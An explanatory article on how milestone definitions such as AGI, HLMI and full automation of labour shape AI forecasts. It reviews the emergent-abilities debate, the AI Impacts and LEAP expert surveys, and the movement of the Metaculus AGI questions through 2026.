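# How milestones such as AGI affect the measurement and forecasting of AI progress

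## What a milestone forecast is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. There is no agreement on how wide the range must be or how close the match, and researchers, companies and forecasters use the term for different things. Much discussion of AI progress still focuses on when AGI will arrive. A prediction of that date is a milestone forecast. It describes progress as the approach to a single event that has either happened or not, which is called milestone framing. The alternative is to track a graded quantity, such as a test score, without setting a threshold.

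Governments, investors and AI companies plan around the dates forecast for milestones such as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had shifted over five years from around mid-century toward the near term. It also concluded that AGI is a family of related concepts and not one well-defined threshold, so some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different definitions of it.

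### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper did not popularize the term. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

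The term came up again independently about five years later. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too provocative because, as he put it in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue) is real AI too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The rival term "strong AI" implied that existing systems were "weak", and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds.

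The term AGI began as a reaction against a field that had narrowed to single tasks such as games, according to Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from everybody else. In both accounts, the term named a research direction, which doesn't require a defined endpoint. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, though some systems are more general than others.

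Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The early AGI researchers expected machines to keep improving past the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser for the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) were general but not very good.

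A single AI system can also be above the human level at some tasks and below it at others, which is called jaggedness. Moravec's paradox, an early version of this observation from 1988, holds that what people find hard is often easy for computers, and vice versa. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a newer example, in which language models solve complex reasoning problems but fail at simple tasks once those tasks get longer.

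Jaggedness makes it hard to assign a single date to human-level AI. Suppose AI reaches the human level at ten kinds of work in ten different years. A milestone that requires all ten falls in the last of those years, and one that requires most of them falls earlier. By that last year, AI may be far beyond the human level at the other nine. Gubrud expected something like this in 1997, when he wrote that AI would probably evolve through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

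### The parts of a forecast

Take the forecast "AI will be able to do a software engineer's job by 2031". To make it into something that events can prove right or wrong, a forecaster needs five things:

- A target, which is what the forecaster actually cares about. Here it is AI that can do the job.
- A measurable quantity that stands for the target, say the share of 500 real programming tasks that a system finishes without help.
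- A threshold on that quantity, say 90%.
- Resolution criteria: the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. They cover who runs the test, which systems count, how much a run may cost, and what happens if the test closes down before 2031.
- A probability distribution over dates. Forecasters call this a timeline, and often report it as one year.

People most easily misunderstand each other about the target of a forecast. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, which could happen years apart. An AI system might do an engineer's work in a laboratory long before most firms allow it to do that work for them.

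There is a different kind of gap between the target and the quantity. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, points out that a person can expect AGI late without expecting slow gains on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, because they may doubt that benchmark scores are good evidence about AGI. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. New benchmark scores, however good, will not settle that kind of dispute.

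Any wording of a milestone forecast involves a trade-off. A forecast that describes the target in ordinary language captures what people care about, but they may later disagree about whether it came true. Tight resolution criteria prevent that dispute, but a system might meet them all and still lack what people cared about. Better definitions would not produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

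A probability distribution over arrival dates can be summarized as a single year in more than one way. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 10% in 2031, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, falls in 2031, because the probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2030 and 55% by the end of 2031. There is no average date if "never" has any probability. The mode and median differ because the distribution is lopsided, since AGI cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. A reader who sees "2028" in one article and "2031" in another may think the forecaster has added three years, even though both come from the same forecast.

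*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, was published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year (his mode), but that his median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later corrected newspapers that had compared the old mode with a new median. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

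### From a trend to a date

A threshold turns gradual change into an event with a date. If an ability doubles every d months, a system now at level A reaches a threshold at level B after d × log₂(B/A) months. The ability grows at the same rate just before and just after that date, which stands out only because the threshold was set at B.

Two people who disagree about what counts as AGI might set bars that differ by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. If the ability doubles every 6 months, AI reaches the higher bar about 20 months after the lower one. If it doubles every 24 months, the gap is 6.6 years. The same disagreement over definitions therefore matters much less when the ability doubles faster.

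An error in the estimated growth rate shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. A threshold a thousand times above the present level is about ten doublings away, which takes 5 years if the level doubles every six months and 20 years if it doubles every two years. Forecasters who agree on the definition of a milestone can therefore differ by 15 years because they assume different growth rates.

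The arithmetic works only for a quantity that can keep doubling. One candidate is the length of task that an AI can complete, which the research organisation METR tracks. An exam score is unsuitable because it stops at 100%. The arithmetic also relies on growth continuing as before after the milestone is reached. That could fail if the milestone itself affects later progress, for instance if it is AI that takes over AI research.

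### Pass/fail scoring and "emergent abilities"

A threshold can also be part of the measurement itself, where it is harder to notice. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p⁵⁰.

| Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of 50 | Chance of getting all 50 right | Number of steps at which success drops below half |
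|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 45 | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 8% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 61% | 69 |

The number of correct steps rises modestly, from 45 to 49.5, but if the whole task is marked right or wrong, a system that could hardly ever do it becomes one that usually can. The last column follows from a formula that Sinha and colleagues derive, in which success falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. When p is already high, a small increase in it therefore greatly increases the length of task a model can finish, so scores on a benchmark of short questions can seem to level off while those tasks are getting much longer.

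Real models can become less reliable as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But by the fifteenth turn, the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs, far sooner than a constant reliability of 0.99 would predict. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns and found that models which saw more errors went on to make more. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness. So p⁵⁰ explains why whole-task scores change so abruptly, but it predicts a particular model's score poorly.

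A dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly involved the same arithmetic. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' trend. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

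In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method had produced the jump in scores. Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size. The chance of getting all L tokens in an answer right is roughly that chance to the power L, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply, but the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly.

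"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from how ability is measured, using the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems. Scoring the same answers with partial credit instead of all-or-nothing turned the jump into steady improvement. With all-or-nothing scoring but many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance, which earlier tests had been too short to detect. The paper also reviews claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, and finds that more than 92% of them rested on just two measures: whether the model put the highest probability on the right option, and whether its answer matched the target exactly.

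One reply was that all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes correct. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Berti and colleagues illustrate this with a sum whose answer is 9724. A model that writes 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that Schaeffer and colleagues had not shown how to predict which measures would jump, or when, so the abilities were still unpredictable in the sense that worried people.

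Other replies were experimental. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training. Performance began to rise once a model's overall error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The same pattern appeared when performance was scored with two continuous measures instead of accuracy.

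Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly support both sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, runs that had learned the skill and runs that had not, even when measured with a continuous score. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. A chart with one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump even when the probability of learning the skill has changed only gradually.

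A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that the choice of measure explains some claimed jumps but not all of them. Sudden jumps in individual skills are also compatible with smooth overall progress. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes one hypothesis, that models learn many separate skills abruptly but at different times, so their combined progress looks like a smooth curve. If this is right, a forecaster can extend the overall trend with some confidence and still have little idea when a particular model will learn a particular skill. Predicting the date of a milestone defined by a single hard task would then be riskier than predicting one defined by an average over hundreds of tasks.

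### What to ask of a milestone

Three questions apply to any milestone, whoever proposed it.

If two reasonable definitions of the same milestone give dates decades apart, the published year depends at least as much on the definition as on progress in AI.

A milestone forecast can be scored only if it has a deadline and resolution criteria that a stranger could apply without asking the forecaster what they meant.

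Reaching a milestone sometimes clearly makes a difference. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, so going from nearly right to right is worth more than all the earlier improvement. A contract can also attach money or legal rights to a milestone that would otherwise mean little. But if an ability is useful in proportion to its level, and grows no faster after the milestone than before it, reaching the milestone changes little.

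## Expert surveys: two wordings of human-level AI, decades apart

Since 2016, the Berkeley research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people at everything, using two wordings that sound nearly equivalent. In all three rounds with published results, the median date for one wording was at least 69 years later than for the other.

### How the surveys work

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which 352 researchers answered. AI Impacts repeated it with 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, using mostly the same questions. The 2023 results first appeared in a preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The final version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025 and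 compares the 2023 results with those from 2022.

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS and ICML. They offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and 15% of the people they reached replied. Such a low response rate can skew the results if those who reply think differently from those who don't. To avoid attracting people with strong opinions, the invitations described the topic only vaguely, and the researchers later compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of human-level AI, but respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it 11 years sooner than other respondents.

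Each forecast consisted of three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Their published median is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%. People who think an event will never happen make that year later. If they are a quarter of the respondents, the others must average 67% before the averaged curve reaches 50%.

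### Every task and every occupation

The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other wording asks about occupations and counts one as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when this is true of all occupations. Both questions came with instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

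| Combined forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

These figures are from the preprint; the journal version has 2136 instead of 2138. The gap between the two medians was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

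The order of the dates is as strange as the gap between them, because respondents placed FAOL after HLMI. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL cannot come after HLMI. People should therefore think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The researchers asked different random groups about each milestone, 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, so individual respondents need not have contradicted themselves. But random groups of that size should hold similar views, so the difference comes from the questions.

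The HLMI forecast also conflicts with a forecast for one of the tasks it includes. Other respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. HLMI requires AI to be capable of that task and every other one, yet the median forecast for HLMI was 24 years.

Stricter definitions sometimes get later dates. The 2012–2013 survey reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...", and the median answer was between 2040 and 2050. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a stricter definition and got a median of 2061. They noted that less demanding definitions should produce earlier forecasts.

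### Asking for a year or for a probability

A second wording effect comes from how the survey asks for a forecast, regardless of the milestone. Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents set probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within set numbers of years, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both versions.

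In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, or about 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, or about 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which produced the well-known figure of 2047. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

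The first survey had the same problem with much nearer events. *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander's review of AI forecasts for the magazine Asterisk, gives an example about classifying images. The experts answered 2020 when asked for the year with a 50% chance of success, but they also answered 50% when asked for the chance of success by 2026.

### Possible reasons for the gap

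Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the forecasts for FAOL are so much later than those for HLMI. There are several possible explanations, some of which can be partly checked against the survey data.

People may see an occupation as more than its tasks, but this explanation works only if respondents took "task" to mean something small and well defined. A machine could beat an accountant at each calculation and still be worse at deciding what to do next or noticing that a client is confused. On a broader reading, those are tasks too, and HLMI already covers every task.

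Members of the public also seem to judge achievements and jobs differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Those beliefs are compatible, because a jagged AI could make a great discovery and still fail at most of an ordinary job. HLMI and FAOL leave less room for such unevenness, since HLMI covers all tasks and FAOL covers all occupations.

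Another suggestion is that "occupation" made respondents think of physical work and "task" did not. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Most answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, building and repair trades should have ranked higher. However, AI researchers may just rate work like their own as hard.

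Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about adoption. This is easier to do when the question is about jobs, because employers, unions and regulators all influence whether a job disappears. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the wording of the question. Language models drafted most of that review, so it is weak evidence of how a human expert reads the question, but human researchers checked the text and did not correct the mistake.

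The two groups also read different things before they answered. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group instead considered four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then thought of one that would be among the last to be automated. This exercise draws attention to the occupation that is hardest to automate, which determines the date of FAOL.

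The HLMI group had no such prompt, and its members may have pictured something easier. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, an area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need 20 more to cover the rest. The median estimate calculated this way was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But a typical area reaching human level is a much weaker milestone than every area reaching it. The similarity between 19 and 24 might mean that HLMI respondents were thinking about typical AI progress and not about every task.

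Alexander's explanation is simpler. He thinks most respondents had no considered answer, so they produced one on the spot, and the wording influenced it. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of gays to serve in the military than supported the right of homosexuals to do so. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. The effect of asking for a year or a probability also supports his explanation, since both questions are about the same event and a difference in meaning can't account for it.

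But that effect was 17 years, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL is four times as large. Unconsidered answers can explain why wording changes the forecasts, but something else must explain a gap this large. An experiment could settle part of the question by having the HLMI group first think about the same list of occupations as the FAOL group.

### Forecasts for single tasks

The surveys also asked about individual tasks, some of which AI has since done. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Alexander graded the 32 tasks on the 2016 list, with judges' help in at least some cases, and compared the results with the 2016 and 2022 forecasts. The table shows six of the tasks.

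| Task | Year achieved, as graded by Alexander | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020 or 2021 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
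| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

The 2016 forecasts look excellent. By Alexander's count, they were too early for six tasks and too late for six. Only one task fell outside the experts' 90% confidence range, because AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. The 2022 forecasts were much worse. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range.

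AI had already done some of the tasks in the 2022 survey, such as winning at poker, and respondents may have suspected a trick. But Alexander could also check tasks that AI had not yet done. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, according to the judges, completed five more tasks on the list. The experts had expected it to be between four and ten years before AI could do those.

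Alexander's explanation is that experts tend to give whatever number of years sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. Someone who always answers "six years" will be right in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but wrong if asked again in 2022. Between the two surveys, the forecast dates would have moved six years later if everyone did this, and not at all if nobody did and no news arrived. The typical date moved three years later. Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had also moved later since 2016.

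The experts were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first. They had expected Angry Birds to be the earliest. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. This is a problem for any milestone that depends on the last task or occupation, because predicting its date requires knowing which one will be last.

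Forecasts since then have mostly erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI progress on questions that resolved by mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that AI experts also underestimated progress over the following period.

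### A newer panel with a longer definition

The 2023 survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another in 2024. Replying to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* in July 2025, Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon". The AI Impacts blog still hadn't listed them in January 2026, and they appear to be unpublished.

More recent expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. The institute surveys the same people in successive waves, with new questions each time. Not all of the experts are AI researchers. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. Superforecasters and members of the public answer separately.

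The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part, since that many had completed both this wave and the first. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

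- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a worker at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute first asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. The institute then asked when that would happen if it did. On that condition, the published median is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047.

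Once the condition is included, an expert who gave the median answer to both questions gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%, which is halfway between its values for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%), so the unconditional median is about 2057. This estimate is approximate because the two medians may come from different people, but a headline that gives only "2050" makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

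The event being forecast is also a majority opinion among panelists, who might take years to agree that a system meets the definition after it already does. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* criticised an earlier LEAP question for a related reason, pointing out that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios, which is different from the probability of each scenario. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability of what the panel will believe.

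A footnote in the institute's article defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks overall is a looser condition than 90% of tasks in every occupation.

LEAP's AGI is in most ways easier to reach than HLMI. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets AI cost more than people do. Yet in 2026, after more than two years of further progress, the LEAP experts gave it a later median date than AI researchers had given HLMI in 2023. The mix of professions may explain some of the difference, and so may the need for the panel to agree. People who volunteer for AI forecasting surveys can give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress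 in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for "HLMI", which in that survey means AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

Experts on the panel also disagree widely with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts, across all questions in the early waves, to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

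### Whether all the forecasts moved the same way

Even if no single date is very reliable, changes in the dates might still be informative. Sarma and colleagues point out that between 2022 and 2023 forecasts moved earlier under both definitions, by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. If the answers were only noise, either forecast could just as easily have moved later.

Several details support this reply. Forecasts for all four named occupations also moved earlier. Adding four venues to the survey in 2023 does not seem to have caused the shift, since respondents from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest. The question format does not seem to have caused it either. Among people who supplied years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues estimated a shift of about 12 years for HLMI, with a confidence interval from 8 to 17, and about 38 years for FAOL, with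 an interval from 13 to 62. The direction is therefore fairly secure for both, but the size of the FAOL shift is very uncertain.

Forecasts under the two wordings did not move together over a longer period. From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI median moved one year earlier, while the FAOL median moved 26 years later. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and found no significant change from 2016. The dates for a 10% chance of HLMI and of FAOL were both slightly later in 2023 than in 2016. Forecasts under every wording therefore moved the same way in only one 14-month interval, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and AI was constantly in the news. Everyone who answered in 2023 had lived through those events, so the shifts under the two wordings are not independent evidence.

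The shift was still probably in the right direction. The 2022 respondents had predicted dates that were too late for all nine tasks Alexander could score, so it made sense to move the forecasts earlier. Other forecasters did the same. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction platform Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. For the 32 individual tasks in both expert surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of the tasks moved later. Most of the change was in the distant milestones, whose dates are the most sensitive to the assumed speed of progress.

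LEAP can measure such changes more cleanly because it can ask the same people the same question again. In the first question it repeated, panelists rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, rather than forecasting a milestone. The scale has ten levels, with credit cards as an example of level 7 and electricity of level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

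## The Metaculus AGI questions and the Turing test

Expert surveys take place a year or more apart and mostly reach different people each time. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post probabilities for future events and earn a score for accuracy, has had two questions about the date of AGI open since 2020. Users can change their answers any day, so the site has a nearly continuous record of how their forecasts have changed.

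### What the two questions require

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020. It asks when a single AI system will be able to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test, in which a human judge chats by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. The test has to be of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots.
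- Score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Score about 600 or more on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.
- Learn the 1984 Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms, within about 100 hours of play.

The system must not need excessive training data, and it can't be "four different ad hoc AIs cobbled together", as Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) put it. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an exam question.

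The stricter question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed on 23 August 2020. It also has four conditions and also insists on one unified system:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges deliberately ask difficult questions.
- Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware.
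- Answer exam questions across many subjects, with at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average.
- Solve 90% of a set of programming problems, of the difficulty found in job interviews, at the first attempt.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept when they take part. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They avoid changing the meaning of an open question, because that would be unfair to people who forecast under the old wording. If they can't establish what happened, they resolve the question as "Ambiguous" and nobody gets a score. The answer to a "when" question is the day a system met the criteria, even if the administrators only decide this months later.

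### How the site combines forecasts

Each user submits a probability distribution over dates. Metaculus combines everyone's latest forecasts into a single distribution, giving newer ones more weight, and publishes the median date.

Metaculus has used a formula that weights recent forecasts much more heavily than older ones. It orders forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. If 1,900 people have forecasts standing, the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight. The published date therefore responds quickly to news, but a few dozen active users can also move it.

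The community's record on AI is weaker than its general reputation suggests. In one earlier tally of its yes/no questions, the community had a Brier score of 0.126 over all questions and 0.237 on AI questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. AI questions may be harder, and the tally did not cover questions about dates, but the result is still a reason not to treat either AGI date as the output of a proven method.

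### How the dates moved

The early figures below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, and from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. The later figures come from dated copies of the Metaculus pages.

| When | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Source |
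|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 50 years away | The Decoder, 80,000 Hours |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
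| 6 December 2026 | no figure | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

Grace and colleagues' figure of 2039 for Metaculus in 2023 probably dates from early that year, before most of the fall.

Between February 2025 and December 2026, the median forecast date for general AI moved more than three years later and then moved back, ending only 11 days later than where it started. Comparing only the first and last forecasts would miss both changes.

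Although both forecasts have a median of April 2030, the December 2026 forecast is more optimistic. In February 2025, users gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. October 2026 passed with the question still open. Someone who held the February 2025 forecast, and learned nothing except that general AI had not arrived, would have to move that first 25% onto later dates. Their new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5%, which is roughly halfway between April 2030 and April 2038, or around 2033 or 2034. The December 2026 median is therefore three or four years earlier than the old forecast would imply after this update.

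The same calculation explains much of the delay in the predicted date for weakly general AI. On 30 June 2025, users gave it a 25% chance by November 2025, 50% by February 2027 and 75% by December 2029. Once November 2025 had passed, the median should have moved to about mid-2028 even without bad news, and in June 2026 it was 23 June 2028. The passage of time explains less of the delay for general AI during 2025. By October, the dates that had passed had held only about a tenth of the probability, enough to move the median by a year and a half at most. Forecasters must also have become more pessimistic, or different people had started to forecast.

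Real users don't all revise their forecasts this neatly. On 26 October 2026, the community forecast gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September 2026, a month earlier. Some users may have believed that a system had already met the conditions without anyone confirming it. Others had probably not looked at their forecasts for a while.

### What happened at each turn

Metaculus doesn't record why people change their forecasts, so readers have to infer the causes from timing. Users can post and vote on "key factors", but these are a poor guide. For example, an entry with 22 votes in Metaculus' October 2025 list for the weakly general AI question was about an AI becoming an art student in Vienna.

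The largest change came in 2022 and 2023, when forecasters brought both dates forward by well over a decade. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that time. The Decoder wrote that advances in language models were "probably" the reason. It is hard to be more certain than that, although no other explanation seems nearly as plausible.

No single event clearly explains why the forecasts shifted to later dates during 2025. The median moved slightly earlier in early 2026, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the general-AI question from 15 March gives September 2032. By June the median had returned to February 2033.

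Between 20 June and 26 October 2026, the forecast date for general AI moved 27 months earlier, and the date for weakly general AI moved almost ten months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and leading results in operating computers and browsers. Astra is an obvious possible cause of the change, but the two copies of the page were four months apart, and much else happened in AI during that time.

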